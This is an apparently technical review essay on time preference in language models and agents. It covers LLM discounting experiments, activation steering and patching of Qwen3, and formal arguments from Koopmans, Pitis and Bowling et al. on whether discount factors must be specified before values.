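In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) measured how much an instruction can change a model's choices. They gave 12 models a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked where in the list each model would first choose the later payment. They converted the answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. For each model, they calculated the average factor when it was instructed to be future-oriented minus the average when it was instructed to be present-oriented, so the largest possible difference was 0.33.

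Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, both reasoning models, came close to that maximum. Some of the other ten, including GPT-4o, discounted more when told to be future-oriented. GPT-4o's answers to the same question were also scattered, although its choices about $1,000 had followed a smooth hyperbola. The size of the sums or the format of the question may explain the difference, but either way the hyperbola does not describe GPT-4o's choices about money in general.

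Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer under every prompt. Mazyaki and colleagues interpret this as a rigid response that ignores the context, rather than a very stable preference. Telling a model that it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe made no clear difference for any of the 12 models.

A large shift shows that a model understands and follows the instruction, but it doesn't reveal the model's time preference without one. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini also chose patiently when told to act as an AI. They may have been choosing as they expect an AI would, just as they chose more patiently when told to act as a finance minister.

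### Two measurements of the same models

The most detailed study is *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026). It used a 27-choice questionnaire that the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues had given to heroin users and to people who did not use drugs. Each choice tests whether a person's discount rate, k, is above or below some value. For example, someone who takes $31 now over $85 in a week has a k above about 0.25 a day. The estimate is the k that agrees with the most answers.

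Claude, Gemini and two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family had k values between 0.0016 and 0.0025 a day when they answered as themselves or as an ordinary adult. In Kirby's study, heroin users had a k of about 0.025 a day and the comparison group had a k of about 0.013. At k = 0.0016, $100 in 100 days is worth about $86 now, and at k = 0.013 it is worth about $43.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues write that models discount three to eight times less steeply than people. The lower end of that range comes from comparing a model playing a heroin user with people who did not use heroin. When the model plays an ordinary adult and is compared with ordinary adults, the ratio is between five and eight.

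They then measured the two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, in another way. For each of the 27 questions, they kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and searched for the later sum at which the model switched its choice, up to 20 times the immediate sum. The models either answered with one word or reasoned first.

| Model and persona | k from the questionnaire | Switches found, one-word answers | Median k | Switches found, reasoning first | Median k |
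|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary adult | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| 4B, heroin user | 0.0041 | 24 of 27 | 0.033 | 3 of 27 | 0.117 |
| 8B, ordinary adult | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |
| 8B, heroin user | 0.0025 | 9 of 27 | 0.002 | 13 of 27 | 0.012 |

By this measure, the 4B model is less patient than Kirby's comparison group when it answers as an ordinary adult. Its median k was 0.018, and its values varied widely from question to question, reaching 0.657. At least for this model, the claim that models are more patient than people therefore depends on how patience is measured.

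The 4B model favored immediate money more strongly when it reasoned before answering. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing "immediate access". In another case it wrote that it would prefer $14 today, then chose the later payment. It also took $47 now over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait when the later payment was $925, even though it gave almost the same reasons for taking the immediate payment both times.

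Reasoning first had the opposite effect on the 8B model, which switched on more questions. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also describe this model as paradoxically patient, but this applies to the heroin-user persona. In that role it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, often because delaying gratification would help its recovery. It chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. Yet its median k in that role rose from 0.002 to 0.012 when it reasoned, while its median k as an ordinary adult changed little.

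The medians leave out questions on which the model never switched. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat these as signs of extreme present bias, which fits the 4B model's answers but cannot fully explain the 8B model's. The 8B model's questionnaire k of 0.0016 means that it chose to wait on most of the original questions, but it had a switching point on only eight. On some of the others, it probably chose to wait whatever the later sum was.

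### Choosing with a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take a deadline into account. They gave 30 models 960 prompts each, offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts told the model to choose what would bring the greatest benefit within a stated period. When that period was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. The prompts also varied the order of the options, their labels and the description of the situation.

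The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a later version of the 4B model and always answers without reasoning first.

| Stated period | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
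| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

With a two-year deadline, the Instruct model always chose whichever option came first, so its answer changed every time the researchers swapped the options. Its figures near 50% therefore do not mean that it was undecided. Only large commercial models, including the Claude models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the option that would arrive in time in at least 95% of cases.

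Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeed by following a simple rule, choosing the early payment for any period under ten years, rather than by reasoning about the deadline. The test can't establish this because the later payment always arrives after ten years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would switch at the same point. Moving that payment to seven years would distinguish the two explanations. The smaller Claude models did become sensitive to the order of the options at 20 and 50 years, which suggests that their success is less general than their scores imply.

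The prompts with no deadline come closer to measuring time preference, but the order of the options affects those answers too. Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the ten-year option when it came second, but only 23% of the time when it came first. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly chose it in either position. Even a consistent choice of $100,000 in ten years over $20,000 in six months shows only that a model's discount rate for money is below about 18% a year, since the larger amount is five times the smaller and arrives nine and a half years later.

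### Where the preference is located

Rios-Sialer and colleagues examined the Instruct model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to find out how it makes these choices. The model has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. Each contains an attention component, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward component, which processes that information further.

The researchers used activation patching. In one example, two prompts were identical except that one included a deadline of eight months. The model chose $20,000 in six months with the deadline and $500,000 in ten years without it. The researchers copied activations from the run with the deadline into the run without it and checked whether the model's choice changed to the $20,000. Copying them at layer 20 restored about a tenth of the difference between the two runs, and at layer 24 nearly all of it.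 The model seemed to store the deadline at the words that stated it and retrieve it just before writing its answer.

Across 71 such pairs, the attention component of layer 24 had the largest effect. Four methods agreed on a region from layer 17 to layer 35, which is more than half of the model. This region also contains information about whether a chain of mathematical reasoning includes mistakes, which suggests that it is not dedicated to time.

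Most of this evidence concerns how the model uses a deadline it has been given. Both prompts included a deadline in 57 of the 71 pairs, and only ten pairs had no deadline in either prompt. In those ten, the feed-forward components mattered much less, and the main effect came from attention in layers 21 and 22. This may mean that the model's default preference depends on a narrower part of the network, but ten pairs are too few to give much evidence for that.

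### Changing the preference from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried to shift the model's choices by adding numbers to its activations, a method called steering. They had it process 300 pairs of answers, each with a short-term and a long-term answer, and subtracted the average activations for the short-term answers from those for the long-term ones. The difference gave them a direction they could add to the activations, or subtract from them, while the model was running.

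The largest reported effect came from layer 22. On 20 questions not used to find the direction, the long-term answer's advantage in average log-probability per token rose from 0.17 to 1.39. This raises its relative odds about 3.4 times, but the figure measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, not how often it would choose that answer. Steering also changed the advice the model wrote, from redesigning systems in one direction to staying calm and dealing with urgent problems in the other. At higher steering strengths, the model's output became incoherent.

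In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) tested whether such a direction also affects choices about money. Shenk worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent. This study used Qwen3-32B, a larger model, with its reasoning turned off. Mráz and Shenk derived the direction from questions about plans and priorities, then had the model advise a user who could take one sum now or another later. The later sum was 1 to 100 times the immediate one, and the delay ranged from an hour to ten years.

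Averaged across delays, the model without steering recommended waiting if the later sum was at least 2.67 times the immediate one. Steering it towards the short term raised this multiple to 8.34, and steering it towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. The effect was greatest at long delays. For a payment in ten years, the model steered towards the short term always recommended the immediate money, even when the later sum was 100 times as large. With steering towards the long term, the multiple for the same delay was less than 1.8. Steering in a random direction of the same size had smaller effects that did not consistently favour either option.

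This is good evidence that steering can change a model's advice about when to take money, but weaker evidence that the direction represents time alone. Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that long-term answers in the training questions also tended to be more abstract and preventive, and short-term ones more practical and reactive. Steering might therefore make the model sound like a strategist, who would also advise waiting. The strongest steering changes were also large, at roughly a third to two-thirds of the size of the activations.

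### Whether the answers reveal a preference

Even perfectly consistent answers from a model might reflect interest rates rather than a preference about time, as people's choices about money can. At 5% a year, $100 grows to about $102 in 160 days, so a person with a savings account and no pure time preference would choose $100 now over $101 in 160 days.

Interest alone does not explain the models' answers. At k = 0.0016, the lowest value on the questionnaire, $100 now is equivalent to about $126 in 160 days. The answers may reflect the risk that the money never arrives, as a sensible person's might if the offer were unfamiliar. The researchers could separate these explanations by stating an interest rate, as *EconEvals* does in its second test, and guaranteeing the payment.

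The model also never receives the money and has nothing to spend it on, so its answer has to be about someone else or an imagined version of itself. The studies differ in who that is:

- *EconEvals* tells the model that it is choosing for a user.
- In the study by Mráz and Shenk, a user asks for advice.
- Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen3 models in the questionnaire to be "a 35-year-old adult with a stable job and average finances".
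- A prompt in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) offers $100 today or $110 tomorrow without saying who gets it.

A model could reasonably give different answers depending on who receives the money. Advising a user with expensive debts to take the money now might be right, but it would not show how the model weighs outcomes in its own plans. Differences between studies may come from who the recipient is as well as from the models.

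Imitation is another possible explanation. Language models learn from text written by people, some of it about impatience and investment, and a model can produce a hyperbolic curve by predicting what a person would say. The 8B model's talk of recovery seems to be an example, since it resembles advice to heroin users more than the choices Kirby's heroin users made. Imitated preferences would still matter in practice if they affected the model's decisions, but a questionnaire does not test whether they do.

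Asking models about something other than money would avoid the problem of interest. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) describes two recent studies about time. Yan and colleagues found that models value travel time much as people do, and Cedro and colleagues found that models differ in how they trade waiting time against money. Both studies measure what time is worth rather than time preference, since someone with no time preference might still pay $10 to save an hour's travel.

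These objections apply less to the results about deadlines and steering, which do not depend on the model having a time preference of its own. A model that chooses a payment arriving too late has failed to follow the instruction, whatever its reason. If steering changes the advice a user receives, the effect on the user is the same whether the model has a preference or is imitating an adviser. But we cannot yet treat the estimates of k, β and δ as stable properties of a model across tasks.

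### From single answers to long tasks

In all of these experiments on money, the model makes one choice at a time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave longer conversations and agents that act on their own, among other settings, for future work. Mráz and Shenk came closer to these settings by having their steered model write travel plans for 180 requests. With moderate steering towards the long term, the plans met more common-sense requirements, while steering towards the short term made them worse. But this measures how well the model plans, which is different from its time preference, because a model could plan a trip badly while caring equally about every day of it.

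A more direct test would give an agent a real choice between earlier and later results. Suppose it has 30 similar tasks to complete and can first spend ten steps writing a tool that saves one step on each task, for a net saving of 20 steps. An agent that understands this and still does not write the tool behaves as if its discount factor were below about 0.915 per task. Researchers could estimate the factor more precisely by varying the number of tasks and the number of steps needed to write the tool, without mentioning money or asking the agent what it prefers.

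As-if discounting could produce the same behaviour if the agent doubts that the tool will work or expects the operator to stop it early, so researchers would have to guarantee both the tool's savings and the number of tasks. They would also have to check that training had not simply rewarded the agent for finishing the first task quickly.

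## Whether time preference must be specified before values

Researchers could estimate an agent's discount factor from whether it writes a time-saving tool, but they would have to assume that every step the tool saves is worth the same to the agent. Estimating the value of those steps would instead require assuming a discount factor. It may therefore seem that one must be specified first, and that time preference is the better candidate because an agent cannot weigh a later reward without it.

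### Three meanings of "before"

Time preference is logically prior to values if there is no fact about what an agent values until the agent has a time preference. It comes first in learning if an observer must know the agent's time preference to work out its values, and first in design if engineers do better to choose it early.

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that anyone who infers a reward function from behaviour has to assume or fit a discount rate. This is a point about inferring values from evidence, and it doesn't imply that an agent's time preference must be specified before its values. Similarly, a surveyor who knows a field's area needs its length to calculate its width, but the field doesn't have a length before it has a width.

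Miller and Yampolskiy's recommendation of time-consistent preferences is design advice, and so is a plan to make an agent safer by giving it a short horizon. Engineers could follow either even if time preference did not logically have to be specified before values.

### The argument for putting time first

No author seems to defend the logical claim outright. A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong came near it by saying that how much one cares about the future is prior to questions about how to get what one cares about. But that only puts time preference before the choice of means, and leaves it among the agent's values. The following argument is therefore a reconstruction:

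1. An agent has definite values only if they settle its choices, including choices between rewards that arrive at different times.
2. A reward function alone does not settle those choices.
3. A discount function is what designers have to add to settle them.
4. Whatever they have to add must come first.
5. Therefore time preference comes before values.

The main argument for specifying time preference first is that agents with the same reward function can behave differently if their discount factors (γ) differ. Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 2 points after ten steps. It waits only if 2γ¹⁰ is more than 1, which requires a γ above about 0.933. An agent with γ = 0.95 therefore waits, while one with γ = 0.9 takes the 1 point now.

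Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make a similar point by comparing rewards to words. They ask what the sequence of rewards 2, −1, 0, 4 means, and answer that rewards get their meaning from the preferences over behaviour that they represent. Connecting rewards to preferences also requires choosing a rule for combining rewards. With equal weights, the sequence is worth 5 points, more than an immediate 3 points followed by nothing, but with γ = 0.5 it is worth only 2.

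This supports the premise that a reward function is not enough to determine an agent's choices, but gives less support to the premise that a discount function must be added. An agent that maximises average reward needs no discount factor. If discounting is not exponential, even a discount function may not determine the agent's choices, because naive, sophisticated and resolute agents can act differently with the same rewards and discount weights.

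Abel and Ho point out that the rule has to combine rewards across possibilities as well as across time. A reward function does not settle whether an agent should take 1 point for certain or a 50% chance of 3 points. By the same reasoning, the agent's attitude to risk would also have to be specified before its values.

The weakest premise in the argument for specifying time preference first is that whatever completes a reward function must come before it. A discount factor also can't determine choices without rewards. With γ = 0.95, an agent offered 1 point now would instead wait ten steps for 2 points, which are worth about 1.20 now, but not for 1.5 points, which are worth about 0.90. By the same reasoning, rewards would also have to be specified before the discount factor.

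Whether time preference must be specified before values depends on what "values" means. If an agent's values are its complete ranking of options, they already include its time preference, so designers cannot specify time preference first. If its values are only its reward function, designers also need a discount function to rank the options, but they can specify the two functions in either order.

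The LessWrong post *Rationalists don't care about the future* comes closest in practice to specifying time preference before values. It takes a discount rate from investment returns, so that the weight given to future outcomes halves every ten years, and assumes that people spread from the centre of the galaxy at the speed of light. The number of stars they can use grows roughly with the square of time, while the weight shrinks exponentially. The post concludes that a rational agent would hardly care about the distant future, whatever happens then.

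The post claims that everything after the first ten years accounts for 3.3% of the total utility, but under its formula, 3.3% is the share from the first ten years. The broader conclusion still holds, because everything after 200 years contributes only about 0.01%.

Several commenters reasoned in the opposite direction, taking the result as evidence against exponential discounting because they cared about the distant future. The post's author had already argued that when intuitions and utility calculations disagree, the intuitions are usually wrong. But the calculation's discount rate was itself an assumption about what people value, and judgements about outcomes can be evidence against it.

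### Koopmans's ranking of whole programmes

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, began with whole consumption programmes, each of which lists what someone consumes in every period of an endless future. His axioms yield both a utility function and a discount factor. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired some technical flaws in his work and stated the conditions as follows:

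- The person can compare any two programmes, and the ranking is transitive.
- The ranking has no sudden jumps as consumption changes (continuity).
- Consumption in the first period sometimes makes a difference (sensitivity).
- How the person trades today's consumption against tomorrow's does not depend on what comes later (initial-tradeoff independence).
- Adding the same first period to two programmes, and delaying everything else by one period, does not change their ranking (stationarity).
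- Every programme is as good as some constant one, and a sufficiently remote future has little effect on the ranking.

Stationarity does most of the work of fixing how time enters. Together with independence, it lets us write the value of a programme as the utility of its first period plus a value for the rest. The rest must keep the ranking it would have if it began today. Under the other conditions, this is possible only if its value is the value it would have today, multiplied by a fixed number δ:

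V(today, rest) = u(today) + δV(rest).

Applying the same equation to the rest, again and again, gives the weights 1, δ, δ² and so on.

Two comparisons between meals show how u and δ come out together. Give bread a utility of 0 and a feast a utility of 1, and suppose that all the programmes below continue with bread from the third day. The person is indifferent between

- a feast today and bread tomorrow, or soup today and a feast tomorrow;
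- soup today and soup tomorrow, or bread today and a feast tomorrow.

If s is the utility of soup, the first indifference means 1 = s + δ. Many pairs fit this, such as s = 0.1 with δ = 0.9, or s = 0.4 with δ = 0.6. The second means s + δs = δ. Only s ≈ 0.38 with δ ≈ 0.62 fits both. We could therefore find out how much the person likes soup without first knowing how impatient they are, and vice versa.

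Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that the preferences determine δ uniquely. The preferences also determine u up to a choice of zero and unit, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit for temperature. The axioms require δ to be below 1 but do not otherwise restrict it. That limit depends partly on the condition about the remote future, which someone who wanted to weight all times equally could reject.

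Koopmans's original version had a problem that bears on the order of specification. An endless programme can have an infinite discounted total, so a theorem has to exclude some programmes. If it excluded them by referring to δ and u, it would assume what it was meant to derive. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this circularity by stating the last condition on the list entirely in terms of preferences.

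A designer cannot always choose a discount factor δ without considering utility. Suppose consumption can grow by 2% a year and the utility of consumption c is cˢ, where s is positive. Total discounted utility is finite only if δ × 1.02ˢ is below 1. A discount factor of 0.985 works if s = 0.5, because utility then grows by about 1% a year. It fails if s = 1, because utility then grows by 2% a year, which is faster than the discounting reduces it.

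These results undermine the premise that anything needed to complete a reward function must be specified first, but only for agents that satisfy the axioms. Bleichrodt and colleagues consider stationarity the most critical condition empirically because people violate it. They add that weaker versions of stationarity can yield hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting, so deriving values and time preference together does not require a constant discount factor.

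### Pitis's state-dependent discount factor

Koopmans's programmes contain no chance events or actions. Pitis derived a similar result for agents that act in an uncertain world. His agent ranks prospects and lotteries over prospects, where a prospect is a starting situation and a policy to follow from there.

His first four axioms are the usual ones for expected utility. If the agent prefers A to B, it does not also prefer B to A. If A is no better than B, and B is no better than C, then A is no better than C. Mixing A and B each with C, at the same odds, does not reverse the agent's preference between them. No option is so good or so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else.

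He adds three axioms about acting over time:

- Policies that lead to identical behaviour from the starting situation rank equally (irrelevance of unrealizable actions).
- Once the agent has fixed its next action, it ranks the ways of continuing the same way just before the action as just after it (dynamic consistency).
- If the agent follows a policy for n steps and then switches to another, the value approaches that of the original policy as n grows (horizon continuity).

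Both the reward and the discount factor follow from dynamic consistency. The agent has one utility scale for the possible continuations before the action and another after it. Both scales rank the continuations the same way, including lotteries over them, so they can differ only in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. In Pitis's equation, the multiplier is the discount factor and the added number is the reward for the action.

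For example, suppose an agent is about to take a step along a cliff path. After the step, it will value one way of continuing at 80 points and another at 50. Before the step, it values the step followed by these continuations at 74 and 50. The difference between the two options is 30 points after the step and 24 before it, so the discount factor is 24/30 = 0.8. The reward for the step is 74 − 0.8 × 80 = 10.

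Another action could give a different discount factor. Pitis describes an agent that walks forever beside a cliff on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down but not climb back up. Staying on the high path is worth 50 points, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. He also assigns values to routes that switch paths, and shows that no constant discount factor fits all the values. With γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the best routes would make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, even though the high path should be worth more.

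A designer who chose a constant γ before considering these values would therefore have ruled them out, although Pitis's axioms allow them. Pitis derives the requirement of long-run discounting from horizon continuity.

### When a goal can be a reward function

The reward hypothesis, due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) asked which goals an agent can pursue by maximising reward. They started with preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and defined goals without reference to the environment.

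They use four standard axioms much like Pitis's. The agent can compare any two lotteries over histories, and its preferences are transitive. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one doesn't change the agent's preference between them. For any three outcomes in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

These four axioms give every history a utility without using a discount factor. If the reward for an experience is defined as the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. This is a counterexample to the premise that designers have to add a discount function.

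The drawback is that the reward for an experience may depend on everything that came before it, so the agent may need a complete memory. For the reward to depend only on the latest experience, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call Temporal γ-Indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ, which can depend on that experience.

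This condition can be tested through choices between lotteries. Let t be the shared experience, and let A and B be two histories. With γ = 0.5, the agent must be indifferent between

- a two-thirds chance of t followed by A, and otherwise B;
- a two-thirds chance of t followed by B, and otherwise A.

Suppose A is worth 10 points and B 4, and that t brings no reward and halves the value of what follows (γ = 0.5). Both lotteries are then worth about 4.67 points. With γ = 1, the chances are equal, and the agent does not care which history t delays. An observer can therefore infer γ from the odds that make the agent indifferent between the lotteries.

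Bowling and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a reward function and a discount factor γ can represent them. The preferences also determine whether the objective is a discounted sum, a total or an average. They determine γ wherever it would affect the agent's preferences, and they determine the rewards up to a choice of unit.

| Work | What the agent ranks | Axiom that governs time | What the ranking yields |
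|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmans | Endless consumption programmes | Stationarity | A utility function and one constant discount factor |
| Pitis | Situations paired with policies | Dynamic consistency | A reward and a discount factor for each situation and action |
| Bowling and colleagues | Finite histories | Temporal γ-Indifference | A reward and a discount factor for each experience |

Some goals violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot has to paint two doors in different colours. If the left door is red, blue is better for the right door, and if the left door is blue, red is better. A reward for the right door that ignores the left one would have to rank blue both above and below red. A discount factor can't fix this, because it multiplies both rewards by the same number. The robot needs to remember the colour of the left door.

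*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another restriction. The first of the standard axioms fails if an agent has goals it cannot compare. Justice and mercy are among the philosopher Ruth Chang's examples of values that may be incomparable. An agent that cannot rank a just outcome against a merciful one does not yet have a complete objective, and a time preference would not supply the missing comparison. This challenges the premise that definite values must settle every choice.

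### Moving weight between reward and discount

Even when preferences satisfy all of these axioms, designers have some freedom in how they divide an objective between rewards and discounting. Bowling and colleagues note that a designer can give an agent the rewards and discount factors separately, or multiply them first and give it only the results. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 2 points after ten steps then becomes a reward of about 1.20 that the agent doesn't discount further.

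Pitis proves the stronger result that, for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, some reward function makes the agent's best policy optimal and gives it a value equal to its utility. The reward for an action is the utility of taking it and then acting as well as possible, minus γ times the expected utility of acting as well as possible from the next situation.

With γ = 0, the reward for an action is its full long-term utility. An agent that considered only its next reward would then act like a far-sighted one, because the designer would have already included the long-term consequences in that reward. So a designer can choose γ first and still get any behaviour that Pitis's axioms allow, but only by fitting the rewards to preferences that already reflect how much timing matters.

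This freedom is limited because the designer must already know the best policy to calculate such rewards. The new rewards can also reverse the ranking of worse policies, as in the cliff example, and an agent that never finds the best policy may have to choose among them. Preserving the complete ranking of policies constrains γ much more tightly than preserving only the best policy.

Proposals for AI objectives often state values and time preference in one formula. *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* suggests giving an AI a goal that people can easily satisfy, such as keeping a tungsten cube on a particular desk. The AI's utility is the time the cube spends there, discounted at 21% a year, so half of the possible utility comes from the first three years. One could instead drop the discounting and define each year with the cube on the desk as worth about 21%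 less than the year before. The AI would rank its options the same way, provided both versions count years from the same date.

*Beyond Short-Termism* instead gives an AI's ethics three settings: how heavily it weighs the future, how widely its concern extends, and which features of people's lives matter. It allows a discount factor above 1 to counteract short-termism, and treats that choice as a constitutional decision. But a factor of 1.01 a year gives an infinite total to any constant benefit that lasts forever, so designers can't safely choose such a factor without considering what the AI values and how long those things last.

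### Letting the agent work out its own discounting

Another reply is that designers should specify values first and let the agent discount only as far as its circumstances justify. The agent could use its knowledge of the world to calculate any discounting of the kind Yudkowsky accepts in *Against Discount Rates*, such as an allowance for possible catastrophes.

Commenters on LessWrong argued about whether this would leave any time preference to build in. One listed instrumental reasons for favouring the present: the agent might be destroyed, become less able with age, or find the distant future hard to predict or influence. These reasons all depend on the agent's situation, so a motorcycle racer should discount more than a nun, and either should discount less after moving to a safer life.

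This commenter warned that an agent with such factors built into its utility function would keep them as it improved itself. Suppose designers set γ = 0.99 a year because the agent has a 1% yearly chance of failing, and engineers later cut that chance to 0.1%. The agent would still give an outcome 100 years away a weight of 0.37. If it calculated the risk itself and had no pure time preference, the weight would rise to about 0.90.

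The other main participant agreed that such considerations do not belong in a utility function, but denied that they explain all discounting. He argued that people may simply care less about lives in the distant future. If so, he said, an AI that takes its values from people should learn this from them, and designers should not impose a discount rate of zero. The two sides disagreed about whether time preference is one of the agent's values or a consequence of them, but neither put it before values.

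An agent can discount future money even if its values include no time preference. A commenter on *Rationalists don't care about the future* compared an investor who discounts at the market rate for its own sake with one who wants money only to buy something in the distant future. If the market returns 5% a year, both prefer 100 units now to 104 next year, and both prefer 106 next year to 100 now. If the return fell to 2%, only the investor saving for the distant purchase would switch to preferring the 104.

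The commenter added that this second kind of investor could build new agents with the market rate written into their utility functions. The rate, which began as a means, would then be part of the new agents' values. Similarly, a learning program may come to treat its estimate of long-term value as if it were an immediate reward.

However, risk and opportunity do not settle every choice. In another example from the LessWrong exchange, a man plans to play the board game Go in a coffee shop forever, gaining 1 point for each win and losing 1 for each loss. Slow games take an hour, and he wins 70% of them. Quick games take 20 minutes, and he wins 60%. Quick play is better because it earns an average of 0.6 points an hour, compared with 0.4 for slow play.

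He can also take a week of lessons, which loses him 50 points and a week of play but permanently turns 1% of his remaining losses into wins. If he plays quickly for 40 hours a week, the first week of lessons loses him 74 points in all and raises his weekly score by about 0.96, so he recovers the lost points in about 77 weeks. Later lessons bring smaller gains, but in an endless future the gains from each one eventually exceed the points lost. If he gives all times equal weight, he always has a reason to take one more lesson, so he never plays.

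A 5% chance of dying each year would solve his problem, because by the same figures he should then stop taking lessons after about 180 weeks and start playing. The values-first reply works here because the risk limits his future. Without such a limit, an agent told to work out its own discounting has no basis for doing so, and the designer has to add a rule for comparing endless futures.

Giving equal weight to all times is also a rule for weighting them. A designer who specifies only rewards and expects the agent to add them up has set pure time preference to zero. This reply is therefore consistent with the premise that a reward function alone does not settle choices. But designers can say what is good without first supplying a preference for sooner rewards.

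### Values that belong to a whole history

All these ways of weighting rewards assume that value arrives at particular moments, but some goals don't work that way. A commenter in the LessWrong exchange objected to chess as an example of discounting because the aim is to win, and winning in 5 moves is no better than in 50.

A discount factor would change that aim. Suppose a program can either win for certain in 50 moves or try for a win in 5 moves that succeeds 80% of the time. If a win is worth 1 point and γ = 0.99 per move, the certain win is worth about 0.61 and the quick attempt about 0.76. The program therefore makes the quick attempt, while a player who cared only about winning would choose the certain win.

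In reply, another commenter pointed out that chess programs do prefer quick wins. This is useful because a program that is indifferent to delay might keep postponing a win. But a designer could get the same benefit by using speed only to break ties. The program would then choose the faster of two moves that were equally likely to win, but would never accept a lower chance of winning to save time.

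One could still describe the chess player as having a discount factor of 1, since the value of a win arrives on the last move. It is harder to say when the value of keeping a promise arrives. Suppose someone promises to return a book in 30 days, and keeping the promise is worth 100 points before discounting. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, keeping it is worth 100 points now if the value belongs to the day of the promise, and about 74 if it belongs to the day the book is returned. The discount factor doesn't determine which date to use. If the value belongs to the whole sequence of promising and returning, neither date is right.

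Preferences about order raise a similar problem. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) separates temporal discounting from preferences about how events unfold, such as the order of courses in a meal. Suppose a diner wants soup before dessert, soup is worth 4 points and dessert 10, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9 per course. Serving soup first is worth 13 points, and serving dessert first is worth 13.6. Any factor below 1 puts dessert first. A factor above 1 would put soup first, but it would also make the agent postpone other good things for no reason.

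In the construction by Bowling and colleagues, the changes in a history's utility add up with equal weight, so patient and impatient agents can both have a discount factor of 1. If someone values a promise kept after 30 days at only 74 points because of the delay, the history's utility rises by 74 points on that day, and the sum counts all of them. A defender of the time-first argument could answer that even these goals may contain a time preference, with a factor of 1, but that factor doesn't show whether an agent is patient.

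Designers can also make such goals fit ordinary reinforcement learning by giving the agent a memory of the relevant events. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* mentions reward machines, which track an agent's progress through a task and give rewards that depend on the stage it has reached. A simple one for the promise would have three stages: no promise, promise made and promise kept. It could give 1 point when the agent reaches the last stage.

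Suppose an agent earns a point for keeping a promise to return a book. Before adding a discount factor, the designer has to decide what counts as keeping the promise and when the agent receives the point, because the factor needs a reward to multiply. The discount factor will then affect how soon the agent returns the book.

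## Learning and combining the values of people who discount differently

An agent that serves people may have to learn their values by watching what they do. Suppose a person is indifferent between 1 point now and a prize after ten steps. If her discount factor is γ = 0.9, the prize is worth about 2.87 points to her when it arrives. If γ = 0.99, it is worth about 1.11. From this choice alone, the agent can't tell whether she is impatient and likes the prize a lot or is patient and likes it a little.

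The two explanations give different predictions when the delay changes. If the prize is 20 steps away, it is worth about 0.35 points now to the impatient person and about 0.90 to the patient one. An agent choosing for her between the prize and half a point now would need to know which explanation is right.

### One pattern of behaviour, many reward functions

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. The observer assumes a behavioural model, which is a rule for how rewards lead to actions, and works backwards from the actions to the rewards.

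In the model that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use, a person takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. If one of two actions is worth 1 point more than the other, she takes it about 73% of the time, with the parameter λ, which controls how random her choices are, set to 1. They prove that for any such pattern of behaviour, any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, and any values v that the observer assigns to the situations, exactly one reward function fits:

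f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Here π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in situation s, and E[v(s′)] is the expected value of the next situation. The observer can measure π but learns nothing about v. In a task with ten situations and four actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find, but the behaviour gives only 30 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each situation must add up to 1.

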